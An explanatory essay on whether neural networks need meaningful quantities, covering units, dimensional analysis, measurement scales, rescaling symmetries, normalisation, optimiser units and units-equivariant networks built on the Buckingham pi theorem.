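# Whether neural networks must compute with meaningful quantities

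## What turns a number into a quantity

In science and engineering, a quantity is a number with a unit, a dimension, a degree of precision and something in the world that it stands for. These make the number meaningful and limit how it can be used, which helps people catch mistakes. An engineer who sees a length added to a time knows there is a mistake before looking at any data.

Neural networks, the learned programs behind language models and a growing number of scientific models, compute with bare numbers. A network may turn temperatures and pressures into a forecast, or text into more text, but the numbers it computes along the way have no declared unit or precision, and nobody specifies what any of them stands for. Whether that matters is an open question for people who model physical systems with networks and for people in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network's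 internal numbers mean.

### One measurement taken apart

Suppose someone measures a table and writes down 1.20 m.

The value is how long the table is, so 1.20 m, 120 cm and roughly 3.94 feet are the same value. NIST, the US standards institute, expresses this in its guide to the SI (the International System of Units) as A = {A}[A], where {A} is the numerical value and [A] is the unit. Going from metres to centimetres multiplies the number by a hundred and divides the unit by a hundred, so the product doesn't change. The bare number 1.20 is therefore the ratio of the table's length to one metre.

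The metre is a unit, a reference amount of length. Length is the dimension, the kind of quantity, and it stays the same when the unit changes. Multiplying and dividing simple dimensions gives the dimensions of more complicated quantities. Kinetic energy is ½mv², and velocity is length divided by time, so the dimension of kinetic energy is L²MT⁻² and its unit is the kg·m²/s², or joule.

A length also has significance, which is how precisely somebody knows it. The last zero of 1.20 m implies a measurement to the centimetre, while 1.2 m leaves the centimetres unspecified. NIST gives the example of 1200 m and 1.200 km, which have the same value. The final zeros of 1200 m might be measured digits or might only fill the places, but those of 1.200 km indicate measured digits. The number of digits shows precision only roughly. Under the *Draft of the ninth SI Brochure* (2016), a measurement result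 needs an estimated value and an uncertainty in the same unit, such as (1.20 ± 0.01) m, and a calculation carries such uncertainties through to its result (error propagation).

Finally, a quantity needs a semantic meaning, such as the length of this table, because "1.20 m" could equally be the height of a child. NIST requires writers to distinguish an object from its attribute, and forbids them to put the missing information in the unit. The lead content of a water sample is 5 ng/L, never "5 ng of lead/L", because the lead belongs in the description of the quantity. The dimension doesn't determine what a number stands for either. Torque and energy share the dimension L²MT⁻², but physicists would not add one to the other.

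A number can have some of these properties without the others. The refractive index of a piece of glass, for example, might be 1.51. It is dimensionless because it is a ratio in which the units cancel, but it is still a measured property with its own precision. So the lack of a unit alone doesn't show that a number is meaningless, and this applies to the numbers inside neural networks too.

### The rules of calculation

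We can add, subtract, equate or compare quantities only if they have the same dimension. For example, 1.20 m + 30 cm = 1.50 m, but 1.20 m + 3 s has no answer. If the units differ, we have to convert them first. Koks (2017), in *Can you take the logarithm of a dimensioned quantity?*, gives the example 3 metres + 3.28084 feet = 4 metres, where adding the numbers without converting would give a meaningless result.

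Matta, Massa and colleagues (2011), in *Can One Take the Logarithm or the Sine of a Dimensioned Quantity*, give a stranger example of what the rule excludes. A stone falls from rest. After a time t its speed is v = gt and the distance it has covered is s = ½gt², where g is the acceleration of gravity. Add the two equations:

$$v + s = gt + \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

Matta and colleagues call this numerically correct and devoid of physical meaning. It is correct for a simple reason: each half is true separately, so the sum comes out right in any consistent set of units. Yet a speed plus a distance stands for nothing. A formula can thus give right answers while passing through a number that measures no property of anything. (The reverse also happens. Both mv² and ½mv² have the dimension of energy, and only one of them is the kinetic energy. Matching dimensions are necessary for a correct physical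 equation, never sufficient.)

Quantities of any dimensions can be multiplied or divided, and their units multiply or divide along with the numbers: 2 m × 3 m = 6 m², and 10 m ÷ 5 s = 2 m/s. Opinions differ on what it means to multiply a metre by a metre, though the answers are the same either way. Koks treats the units as a bookkeeping "shadow" that accompanies a calculation with pure numbers. *A concise summary of the International System of Units, SI*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), applies the ordinary rules of algebra to both number and unit.

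Exponentials, logarithms and sines take only dimensionless arguments. In the Arrhenius equation for the rate of a chemical reaction, $k = A\exp(-E_a/RT)$, both $E_a$ and $RT$ are energies per mole, so their units cancel. Some software enforces this rule. For example, the unit calculator described in GNU's *Built-in Functions* returns the error "Unit not dimensionless" for sin(3 kg).

Koks shows that the same length can get two different logarithms if the reference length isn't stated. The natural logarithm of X is the area under the curve 1/x from 1 to X. For 2 km, starting the area at 1 km gives about 0.69. For 2000 m, starting it at 1 m gives about 7.6. The results differ because the "1" in the definition stands for a different length each time. Writing ln(x/1 m) or ln(x/1 km) makes the reference explicit, and the two results then differ by exactly ln 1000, as they should.

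Matta and colleagues argue that an exponent must be dimensionless because an exponent with dimensions has no physical meaning. Koks adds that if exponents could have dimensions, the exponential would no longer be its own derivative. A popular argument for the same rule is that exp(2 m) would expand into 1 + 2 m + (2 m)²/2 + …, a sum of numbers, lengths and areas. That argument is wrong, because each power of x in a Taylor series is multiplied by a derivative whose dimension cancels that of the power.

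Dividing by a named reference is an old and general method, which Baez (2024) traces through the history of mathematics in *Dimensional Analysis in Algebra and Geometry*. If x is a length, the equation 2x² = x + 3 equates an area to a length plus a pure number. In 1637, Descartes avoided this kind of problem with a "unity", in effect a length of size one, and multiplied or divided by it when a term had too few or too many dimensions. With z for the unity, the equation becomes 2x² = xz + 3z², and every term is an area. Around 1670, Newton went further and defined a number as the ratio of one quantity to another of the same kind taken as one. Before that, people mostly used numbers to count particular things. According to *Basic Measurement Theory*, the ancient Egyptians could not think of 2 + 3 by itself, only of adding bushels of wheat to bushels of wheat. Arithmetic without units was an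 advance because the same sums apply to both wheat and milk.

It has a cost, which shows in the difference between two sorts of equation. NIST calls l = vt a quantity equation: distance is speed times time, in whatever units. A numerical-value equation relates the bare numbers. With distance in metres, speed in kilometres per hour and time in seconds, it reads

$$\{l\} = \frac{1}{3.6}\,\{v\}\,\{t\}$$

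and the 3.6 is right for those units and no others. Someone who sees only the numbers has no way to tell whether 3.6 is a fact about motion or a leftover from the choice of units. Physicists avoid the trouble where they can by working in dimensionless ratios, and the Buckingham pi theorem guarantees that any physically meaningful equation has such a form.

### Scales, and when a statement means something

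Lengths and masses are clearly measurable, but human sensation is a harder case. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to decide whether anyone can measure it, and after seven years its members still could not agree on what measurement is. To resolve the dispute, the psychologist Stevens proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that measurement is assigning numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules give different kinds of scale. The kind of scale depends on how far one could change all the numbers and still use the scale for the same purpose.

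| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Example | A statistic that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football players | number of cases |
| Ordinal | order | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | median |
| Interval | order and differences | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | mean |
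| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | x′ = ax, with a positive | length, mass | coefficient of variation |

The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero. The Celsius zero is arbitrary, set at the freezing point of water, so a day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68° and 50°, a ratio of 1.36, and on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the ratio is about 1.04. Comparisons between differences don't depend on the zero. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 15 °C, and the same is true in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 9). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives a similar warning about questionnaires. When people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7.

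Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, turned this into a test for statements. A statement that uses numerical quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" fails because its truth depends on an unstated unit. "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" passes because the ratio of the two masses is the same in any unit.

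In his less obvious example, a psychologist has a test whose scores only rank people and wants to divide each score by the person's age. A 7-year-old scores 3 and a 12-year-old scores 7, so the younger child has the lower ratio, 0.43 against 0.58. Changing the 3 to a 6 keeps the order of the scores, and so loses nothing that the test measured, but it raises the younger child's ratio to 0.86, which is now the higher of the two. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but scores that only rank people can't support a comparison of these ratios.

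A false statement can still be meaningful. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* includes an example from Roberts, in which a person claims to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo. The claim is meaningful because it is false on every scale of weight.

Stevens did not insist on applying the test strictly. Psychologists routinely average ordinal scores, which the theory rules out, and he granted that the practice often leads to fruitful results. Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, objects to strictness on more principled grounds. He argues that any unambiguous statement that fails the test can be made to pass by writing out its hidden constants, the ones whose numerical values change with the unit. For example, "greater than 10⁶" becomes "greater than 10⁶ times the mass of one gram". This seems right, and it makes the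 test more a way to detect missing information than a ban, though supplying that information requires knowing what the hidden constant is.

Suppes tried two formal definitions of meaningfulness, and under both of them meaningful true premises can have meaningless consequences. For example, it is plain arithmetic that any number greater than 2 is greater than 1. It follows by logic alone that if the mass of a pebble, with no unit given, is greater than 2, then it is greater than 1. Under one of the definitions, this consequence is meaningless. Suppes wanted to eliminate such formulas, but he conceded that there are reasons to think they are essential to scientific deduction. If so, sound reasoning may include intermediate steps that mean nothing by themselves, and a neural network consists almost entirely of intermediate steps.

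### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as instrument readings, pixel brightnesses, or numerical codes for pieces of text. Each element of the first layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant $b$ to get $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$, and then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The results feed the next layer, and so on to the output, which may be a predicted energy or a set of probabilities for the next word. A single number, called the loss, measures how far the output is from the right answer on known examples. Training repeatedly computes the loss and adjusts every weight slightly in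 the direction that reduces it. The usual loss depends only on the output, so training does not directly require the numbers in between to have a unit or to stand for anything.

Four terms recur in work on what those numbers mean. An activation is a number that the network computes between input and output. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents, often as a direction in the space whose coordinates are the activations. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. In a causal intervention, researchers change activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. They need interventions as well as probes because a probe may detect information that the network never uses.

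### Three questions that people run together

"Do networks need meaningful quantities?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

The question can mean whether a network must respect units, dimensions and the rest to be accurate. One accurate network that ignores them would show that it need not for that task. The sum of a falling stone's speed and distance already gives a small reason to doubt that it must. Even if respecting units is unnecessary, it might still help, for example by letting a network learn from fewer examples or handle inputs unlike those it trained on.

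One can also ask whether networks in fact contain such quantities. Researchers have to test this separately for each network and each property, because a model might represent a number's size but not its unit. If meaningful quantities were necessary for accuracy, every accurate network would contain them. But finding something that behaves like a length in one network shows only that training can produce it, not that accuracy requires it.

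The question may instead be whether people need the numbers inside a network to be meaningful before they can understand the network and rely on it. A pocket calculator multiplies 2 by 3 without tracking units, and its owner trusts it because they know which operation it performs and keep track of the units themselves. In a trained network, nobody chose the intermediate operations or kept track of what the numbers stand for. People might therefore need meaningful quantities even if the network works perfectly well without them. They might also be content to test only its outputs, as they do with much else they rely on.

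## What happens to units inside an ordinary network

A hidden element in a network receives two inputs, an object's length of 2 m and its mass of 3 kg. If both weights are 1 and there is no added constant, the element computes 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. If the length is given in centimetres instead, the input becomes 200 and the element computes 203, although the object is the same.

Although 2 m + 3 kg has no answer, the 5 can be meaningful, because the element multiplies before it adds and the weights can have units too. If the first weight is 1 per metre and the second is 1 per kilogram, both products are plain numbers and can be added. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a weight's unit must be the output's unit divided by the input's. Anyone who converts the length to centimetres must therefore also change the first weight to 0.01 per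 centimetre, and 0.01 × 200 + 3 is 5 again. The 203 came from converting the length but not its weight.

The computer stores that weight as 1, without the "per metre", so the network outputs 203 with no error message. At best, whoever prepared the data knows the unit.

The effect of the unit then depends on the nonlinear function. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. A length of 0.5 m comes out as 0.5 in metres or 50 in centimetres, and a later weight can undo the factor of a hundred. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so a later weight can't undo the change of unit. tanh(0.5) is about 0.46, but tanh(50) and tanh(60) are both almost exactly 1, so lengths of half a metre or more become practically indistinguishable when given in centimetres. Kim and colleagues therefore require a dimensionless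 input for tanh, such as x/s, where s is a stated length. Koks's logarithms needed a reference length for the same reason.

### Standardising the data

The usual precaution is to standardise each input by subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Lengths of 1, 2 and 3 m have a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of about 0.82 m, so 3 m becomes (3 − 2)/0.82, or 1.22. In centimetres, the calculation is (300 − 200)/82, which is also 1.22. The unit cancels because one length is divided by another. Subtracting the mean also removes an arbitrary zero, so Celsius and Fahrenheit data give the same standardised values.

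Standardisation therefore only removes the effect of converting the whole dataset to new units. It doesn't show which combinations of inputs matter. A stone takes a time √(2s/g) to fall from a height s, where g is the gravitational acceleration, so if the data come from several planets, doubling both s and g leaves the time unchanged. The network receives standardised s and standardised g as separate numbers and has to learn from examples that the time depends only on the ratio of s to g.

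New data on a different scale from the training data are a problem too. Suppose the network was trained on heights of 1 to 3 m and then receives a tower of 200 m. The standardised input is about 242, whereas the largest in training was 1.22. A height of 2 m entered in centimetres also gives 242, so the network treats the tower and the typing error identically. Standardising the new data by its own mean and spread is worse. Heights of 100, 200 and 300 m then give the same inputs as 1, 2 and 3 m did in training, although the stones take ten times as long to fall.

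*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) points out that dividing a variable by its mean or maximum makes it unitless, but the choice of constant is still arbitrary. In standardisation, that constant depends on the examples in the dataset.

### The rescaling freedom

Standardisation fixes the scale of the inputs. Nothing similar fixes the scale of the activations in a ReLU network. Let an element have incoming weights w, constant b and outgoing weight v, so that it contributes v ReLU(w·x + b) to the next layer. Multiply w and b by a positive number a, and divide v by a:

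$$\frac{v}{a}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a(w\cdot x+b)\big)=\frac{v}{a}\,a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$$

This does not change the network's output for any input. With a = 10, the activation of 5 from the opening example becomes 50, and nothing downstream changes. The scale of each element's activation is therefore arbitrary, which matters to anyone who wants to read activations as quantities. In a layer of a thousand such elements, a can be chosen independently for each one. Elements with tanh cannot be rescaled this way, because tanh(10z) is not 10 tanh(z).

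Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this freedom to challenge a popular explanation of why networks generalise (do well on data they did not train on). On this explanation, good networks end their training in flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely raise the loss. Such a network still works when its weights are imprecise, which suggests that it has not memorised accidental details of the training data.

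A network with two weights, w and v, can show the problem. Its input and target are both 1, and its loss is (v ReLU(w) − 1)². At w = 1 and v = 1, the loss is zero and its curvature, the second derivative with respect to w, is 2v² = 2. At w = 0.1 and v = 10, the network computes the same function and so generalises equally well, but the curvature is 200.

Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum with nonzero curvature in a ReLU network, there are other weights that compute the same function and have arbitrarily large curvature. They also show that the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant has infinite volume for every minimum, so this volume can't distinguish good minima from bad ones. A third measure is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. They shrink the first layer's weights until setting them all to zero falls within that distance,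 so the measured rise is at least as large as the rise from ignoring the input. They could not find the same fault in a version of this measure that searches only a random subset of directions.

Curvature has units of loss divided by weight squared, so comparing the curvatures of two networks without fixing the scale of the weights is like Suppes's claim that the mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶, which gives no unit. Dinh and colleagues accept that minima which generalise well tend to be flatter in practice, but they deny that flatness can explain this unless one specifies how the weights are parameterised. Others have looked for measures that rescaling does not change, and *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes one. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) still described the general problem as unsolved,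 because rescaling neuron by neuron could change measures that withstood simpler rescalings.

### What normalisation discards

Many networks also contain steps that rescale activations on purpose. LayerNorm takes one vector of activations, subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and LayerNorm adds a learned shift. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), modern language models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm.

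LayerNorm and RMSNorm combine different coordinates of a single example, whereas standardising the data combines values of one input across many examples. If LayerNorm were applied directly to a length and a mass, it would average metres with kilograms. Kim and colleagues therefore allow a single scale for a vector only if all its coordinates share a unit.

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Language models use it to choose the next word, and also in attention, the step that decides how much each piece of text draws on the others. Here is what the three operations do to three vectors, leaving out the learned gains and shifts:

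| Operation | (1, 2, 3) | (10, 20, 30) | (101, 102, 103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) |
| RMSNorm | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) | (0.99, 1.00, 1.01) |
| Softmax | (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) |

LayerNorm discards both a common factor and a common shift. RMSNorm discards only the factor and softmax only the shift.

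Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes softmax's output, so differences between scores have to be dimensionless. Kim and colleagues explain that exponentiating such a difference gives the ratio of two probabilities, which can't depend on a choice of unit. In attention, each score is a product of two vectors, a query and a key, and models commonly divide it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in each vector. Kim and colleagues derive the more general divisor √d·s_Q·s_K, where s_Q and s_K are the typical sizes of a query coordinate and a key coordinate. Dividing by √d alone amounts to assuming that both sizes are 1.

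The loss of magnitude shows up in experiments. *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) describes small networks trained to reproduce points in a plane, at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 from the origin, after passing them through a normalising step. The networks failed to recover the distances with RMSNorm but succeeded with batch normalisation, which takes its statistics from many examples at once. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) similarly argues that normalising every query and key removes most of the information in their magnitudes, and that the learned gain can't restore it because the same gain applies to all pieces of text.

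One large coordinate can also shrink the rest. RMSNorm leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) as it is, but turns the ones in (1, 1, 1, 100) into 0.02. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) analyses this effect in video-generating networks, where a single huge activation weakens the other coordinates' contributions.

Still, a normalising step discards only the overall size of the vector it receives, so a network can keep a magnitude in another form. Suppose an earlier layer supplies a constant 1 next to a number x. After RMSNorm, the ratio of the two coordinates is still x. The constant serves as a fixed reference for measuring x, like Descartes's "unity". *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that such added constants were the only thing that made a simplified attention network sensitive to the scale of its input at all. In a full transformer,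 the design behind most language models, the residual stream also makes the network sensitive to scale. Each layer adds its output to this running vector, and the normalising steps usually work on a copy of it.

Whether the loss matters depends on the task. Kim and colleagues prove that if the right answer doesn't change when the inputs are rescaled, the normalised vectors contain everything needed to compute it. If the answer depends on absolute size, the network has to store that size elsewhere.

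### The units of a training step

Training has a units problem of its own. Gradient descent, the basic method, changes each weight by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a number that somebody chooses. The derivative has the units of loss divided by weight. The change has to have the units of a weight, so η needs the units of weight squared divided by loss. Take the weights of the opening example, 1 per metre and 1 per kilogram, and a dimensionless loss. The first weight needs a learning rate in m⁻² and the second needs one in kg⁻². A single number can't be right for both except by luck, and changing either unit would spoil the luck. Surace and colleagues call this the "unit problem" and conclude that each parameter with its own unit needs its own rate.

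Changing the units of an input can greatly change the size of a training step. Suppose a network predicts wx, where w is its only weight, and is trained on one case in which x is 2 m and the correct answer is 4. The weight should be 2 per metre. It starts at 1 per metre, the loss is the squared error and the learning rate η is 0.1. In metres, the derivative is −8, so one step raises w to 1.8. In centimetres, the same starting weight is 0.01 and the derivative is −800, so one step adds 80 to w. A step equivalent to the one in metres would add only 0.008, so the step in centimetres is ten thousand times too big.

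Newton's method avoids this by dividing the first derivative by the second. The result has units of (loss/weight) ÷ (loss/weight²), which simplifies to weight, so it can be subtracted from a weight. For a quadratic loss like this one, *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows that the best learning rate is the inverse of the second derivative, and that gradient descent diverges above twice that rate. The best rate here is 0.125 with x in metres and 0.0000125 with x in centimetres. But a large network has too many second derivatives to compute for Newton's method.

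Zeiler (2012), in *ADADELTA*, used the units argument to design a cheaper method. He observed that the step in gradient descent has the units of the gradient, not of the parameter. Another method, ADAGRAD, divides the gradient by the accumulated size of past gradients, so its step has no unit at all. He therefore divided by the typical size of recent gradients and multiplied by the typical size of recent steps:

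$$\Delta w_t=-\frac{\mathrm{RMS}[\Delta w]_{t-1}}{\mathrm{RMS}[g]_t}\,g_t$$

Here g is the gradient, and the result has the units of a weight. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides a running average of the gradient by the root of a running average of its square. That ratio is dimensionless, so Adam's learning rate has to have the units of a weight. This is the weight after one step of each method, converted to "per metre" so that the two columns should agree:

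| Method | Units of the learning rate | Data in metres | Data in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | weight²/loss | 1.8 | 8001 |
| Newton | none | 2 | 2 |
| Adam | weight | 1.1 | 11 |
| ADADELTA | has no learning rate | 1.004 | 1.45 |

Adam's step is wrong by a factor of a hundred rather than ten thousand. In general, rescaling a layer requires changing the learning rate by a power of the scaling factor. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) shows mathematically that this power is twice as large for gradient descent as for Adam.

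ADADELTA also fails the test, despite its correct units. At the start it has no past steps to measure, so it uses a small constant instead (10⁻⁶ under the square root in the calculation above), and that constant has no units. Zeiler's experiments on handwritten digits were still encouraging. After six passes through the data, ADADELTA's test error stayed between 1.83% and 2.59% over all the settings he tried, while gradient descent's ranged from 2.26% to 58.10% depending on the learning rate. But after fifty passes, momentum, an older method with incorrect units, did better than ADADELTA. The results also don't show that correct units helped, because ADADELTA differs from ADAGRAD in forgetting old gradients too, and Zeiler did not test the two changes separately.

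Removing every unit also wouldn't settle how to take a gradient descent step. Surace and colleagues rewrite a dimensionless parameter x as √x, and gradient descent then follows a different course to the same minimum. The steepest direction depends on how one measures distance between parameter settings. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) notes that the ordinary gradient assumes Euclidean distance, which in effect treats a change of 1 in any weight as the same distance.

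### Recent work on scale

Much of the work since 2025 deals with width, the number of elements in a layer. Width has no unit, but it causes a similar difficulty, because a learning rate that suits a narrow network may be wrong for a wide one. The maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, sets initial weights and learning rates according to width so that a rate tuned on a small model still works on a large one. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) tested a combination of Muon (an optimiser that equalises the strength of an update in different directions) and a variant of Adam, and found that the best rate roughly carried over under μP but not under the standard scheme. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) derives a rate inversely proportional to the number of inputs for AdaMuon, which adds Adam's division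 to Muon. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) argues that weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, could be more important than μP in practice.

Kim and colleagues go furthest in treating all this as dimensional analysis. They give every internal vector a "neural unit", a rule for how the vector changes when someone rescales part of the network. These units don't describe what the vectors represent, but they can be used to find inconsistencies. By their rules, Muon has the same fault as Adam, and multiplying the step by the typical size of the weights would fix both.

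They also built two language models on these rules. The Gauge-Canonical Transformer normalises the residual stream after every addition, and it trained stably over a sixteenfold range of learning rates. Its 124-million-parameter version, using a learning rate tuned on a smaller model, reached a validation loss of 3.045, against 3.091 for a conventional model with normalised queries and keys. nGPT, an earlier design that keeps its vectors at a fixed length without any theory of units, reached 3.043. The other model, which adds unit corrections to a conventional transformer, had the highest loss of all the architectures in a matched comparison. Controlling the size of activations seems to help training, but making the units consistent does not by itself make a language model more accurate.

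The gain was clearer where the data had physical units. Kim and colleagues trained networks to solve two equations from physics, using a loss that was the sum of an error in the data and an error in the equation. The two errors have different units, so each must be divided by a reference amount in its own unit before they are added. With this division and a matching scale for the output, the worst relative error was 1.5% as the units varied over a factor of ten thousand. Networks that weighted the two errors equally, or adjusted the weighting during training, got worse in at least one system of units.

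### Why accuracy can survive

An ordinary network can still be accurate on the kind of data it trained on. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer of enough ReLU or tanh elements can approximate any continuous function to within any positive tolerance everywhere in a closed and bounded region of inputs. The theorem uses only numbers without units. It doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, or that the network will be accurate outside the region.

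A network with three elements can estimate the area of a square from its side x in metres:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

The output is exact for sides of 0, 1, 2 and 3 m, and between those points it is off by at most 0.25 m². More elements would reduce the error. Outside that range the output continues in a straight line, so a side of 10 m gives 44 m² instead of 100 m². If someone enters a side of 3 m as 300, the output is 1494, but the correct area is 9 m², or 90,000 cm².

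One can still assign units to this network. If the thresholds are 1 m and 2 m and the outgoing weights are 1 m, 2 m and 2 m, every term is an area. With all these constants converted to centimetres, an input of 300 gives exactly 90,000. The network's constants therefore depend on the metre, just as the 3.6 in the speed equation depended on kilometres per hour. Between 0 and 3 m, the network works equally well whether or not anyone knows this, so a low error on test cases from that range is no evidence that it would work with inputs in centimetres. A network that gives matching answers in every system of units needs that property, called units equivariance, built in. *Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) set out to do this.

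## Networks that give the same answer in any system of units

When someone converts a function's inputs to new units, the output should change by the matching conversion and in no other way. Villar and colleagues write this property, units equivariance, as

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

Here x is the list of inputs and g is a change of units (later, g means gravity again). The left side converts the inputs and then applies the function f, while the right side applies f and then converts the output. The function is units equivariant if the two sides are equal for every x and g.

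The function f(x) = x², which computes the area of a square from its side, gives the same answer in any system of units. Converting the side from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100, so the function's output is multiplied by 10,000, as the conversion from m² to cm² requires. The small ReLU network that estimated areas does not have this property.

With several inputs, the conversions can be less obvious. Villar and colleagues imagine a function that takes a mass, a length and an acceleration and returns a time and an energy. Suppose we measure time in fifths of a second instead of seconds. The numbers for mass and length stay the same, but the number for acceleration shrinks by a factor of 25, because its unit has time squared in the denominator. To return the same time and energy as before, a units-equivariant function must give a number 5 times as large for the time and a twenty-fifth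 as large for the energy.

### Passive and active symmetries

A symmetry is a change that leaves something unchanged. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) uses a distinction from physics between two kinds. A passive symmetry comes from a choice in how the data are described, such as the units, the direction of the coordinate axes or the numbering of a graph's points. It holds exactly, by definition, so no experiment could refute it. An active symmetry is a regularity in the world. People discover it by observation, and later observations could show that it is only approximate.

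Their example is protein folding. A protein folds the same way whichever axes a researcher uses to record the positions of its atoms, which is a passive symmetry. Whether it also folds the same way in an upside-down test tube is an empirical question about proteins. It may well do so, but only because the Earth's gravity has no noticeable effect on the folding.

Changing units is passive too, since measuring a pendulum in feet does nothing to the pendulum. Units equivariance still has some consequences for the world. Turning the protein, the Earth and everything else that matters through the same angle would be mathematically the same as turning the axes the other way. So a passive symmetry also predicts what happens under real changes, provided that the inputs include everything relevant.

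That proviso is an empirical claim that can be false. Villar, Hogg and colleagues compare testing it to causal inference. A researcher can rotate the molecules and see whether they fold differently. If they do, the data must be missing a direction that matters, such as the direction of gravity.

### The Buckingham pi theorem

Suppose a physically meaningful equation relates n quantities whose units are built from k independent base units. The Buckingham pi theorem states that one can rewrite the equation using only n − k dimensionless products of powers of those quantities. The physicist Edgar Buckingham published the theorem in 1914, although the mathematician Joseph Bertrand had proved a version in 1878.

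The choice of units is arbitrary. For a pendulum, one could use its own length as the unit of length, its own mass as the unit of mass, and a unit of time that makes gravitational acceleration equal to 1. Length, mass and gravitational acceleration then equal 1 for every pendulum, so only dimensionless quantities can differ from one pendulum to another. Since the choice of units can't affect the answer, these quantities must be enough to determine it.

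Only independent units are counted. Three velocities involve two base units, the metre and the second, but these always occur together as metres per second, so they count as one. The three velocities therefore give two dimensionless ratios.

### From a table of exponents to a trained network

Villar and colleagues turn the theorem into a recipe that works with almost any learning method. Take a pendulum, and suppose that a network has to predict its period T, the time of one full swing, from its length L, the gravitational acceleration g, its mass m and the angle θ from which someone releases it. The recipe begins by writing down the exponent of each base unit in each quantity:

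| Quantity | Kilogram | Metre | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length L | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gravity g | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Mass m | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Angle θ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period T (the output) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next step is to find whole-number powers for which the units of $L^a g^b m^c$ cancel. The metres cancel if a + b = 0, the seconds if −2b = 0 and the kilograms if c = 0. All three powers must therefore be zero, so no combination of length, gravity and mass is dimensionless, and the network's only input is θ. This agrees with the theorem, since four inputs minus three independent units leaves one. For longer lists, Villar and colleagues solve the equations with a standard algorithm from integer algebra.

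The network then trains on the dimensionless inputs alone, and its output has no unit either. To restore the unit, the recipe multiplies that output by a product of the original inputs which has the unit of the answer. For a period in seconds, the equations are a + b = 0 and −2b = 1, so b is −½ and a is ½. Those aren't whole numbers. But the square of the period has the unit s², and L/g has the same unit. The network therefore learns the function F in

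$$T^2=\frac{L}{g}\,F(\theta)$$

and the user takes the square root at the end. The restriction to whole numbers is a convenience, and Villar and colleagues use a square root themselves in one of their experiments.

The mass has disappeared before anybody collected any data. Length and gravity now occur only as a ratio, which standardisation alone would not achieve.

Suppose that every pendulum in the training data is 1 m long and swings on Earth, where g is 9.81 m/s². One released from 60° has a period of 2.15 s, so the network learns that F(60°) is about 45.5. On the Moon, where g is 1.62 m/s², the formula gives T² = 45.5/1.62 = 28.1 s² for the same release, and the resulting period of 5.30 s is correct. An ordinary network that takes g as an input would have received 9.81 in every training example, and nothing in its training would determine what it does with 1.62. The dimensionless network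 has already trained on releases from 60°, so the lunar pendulum is not a new case for it.

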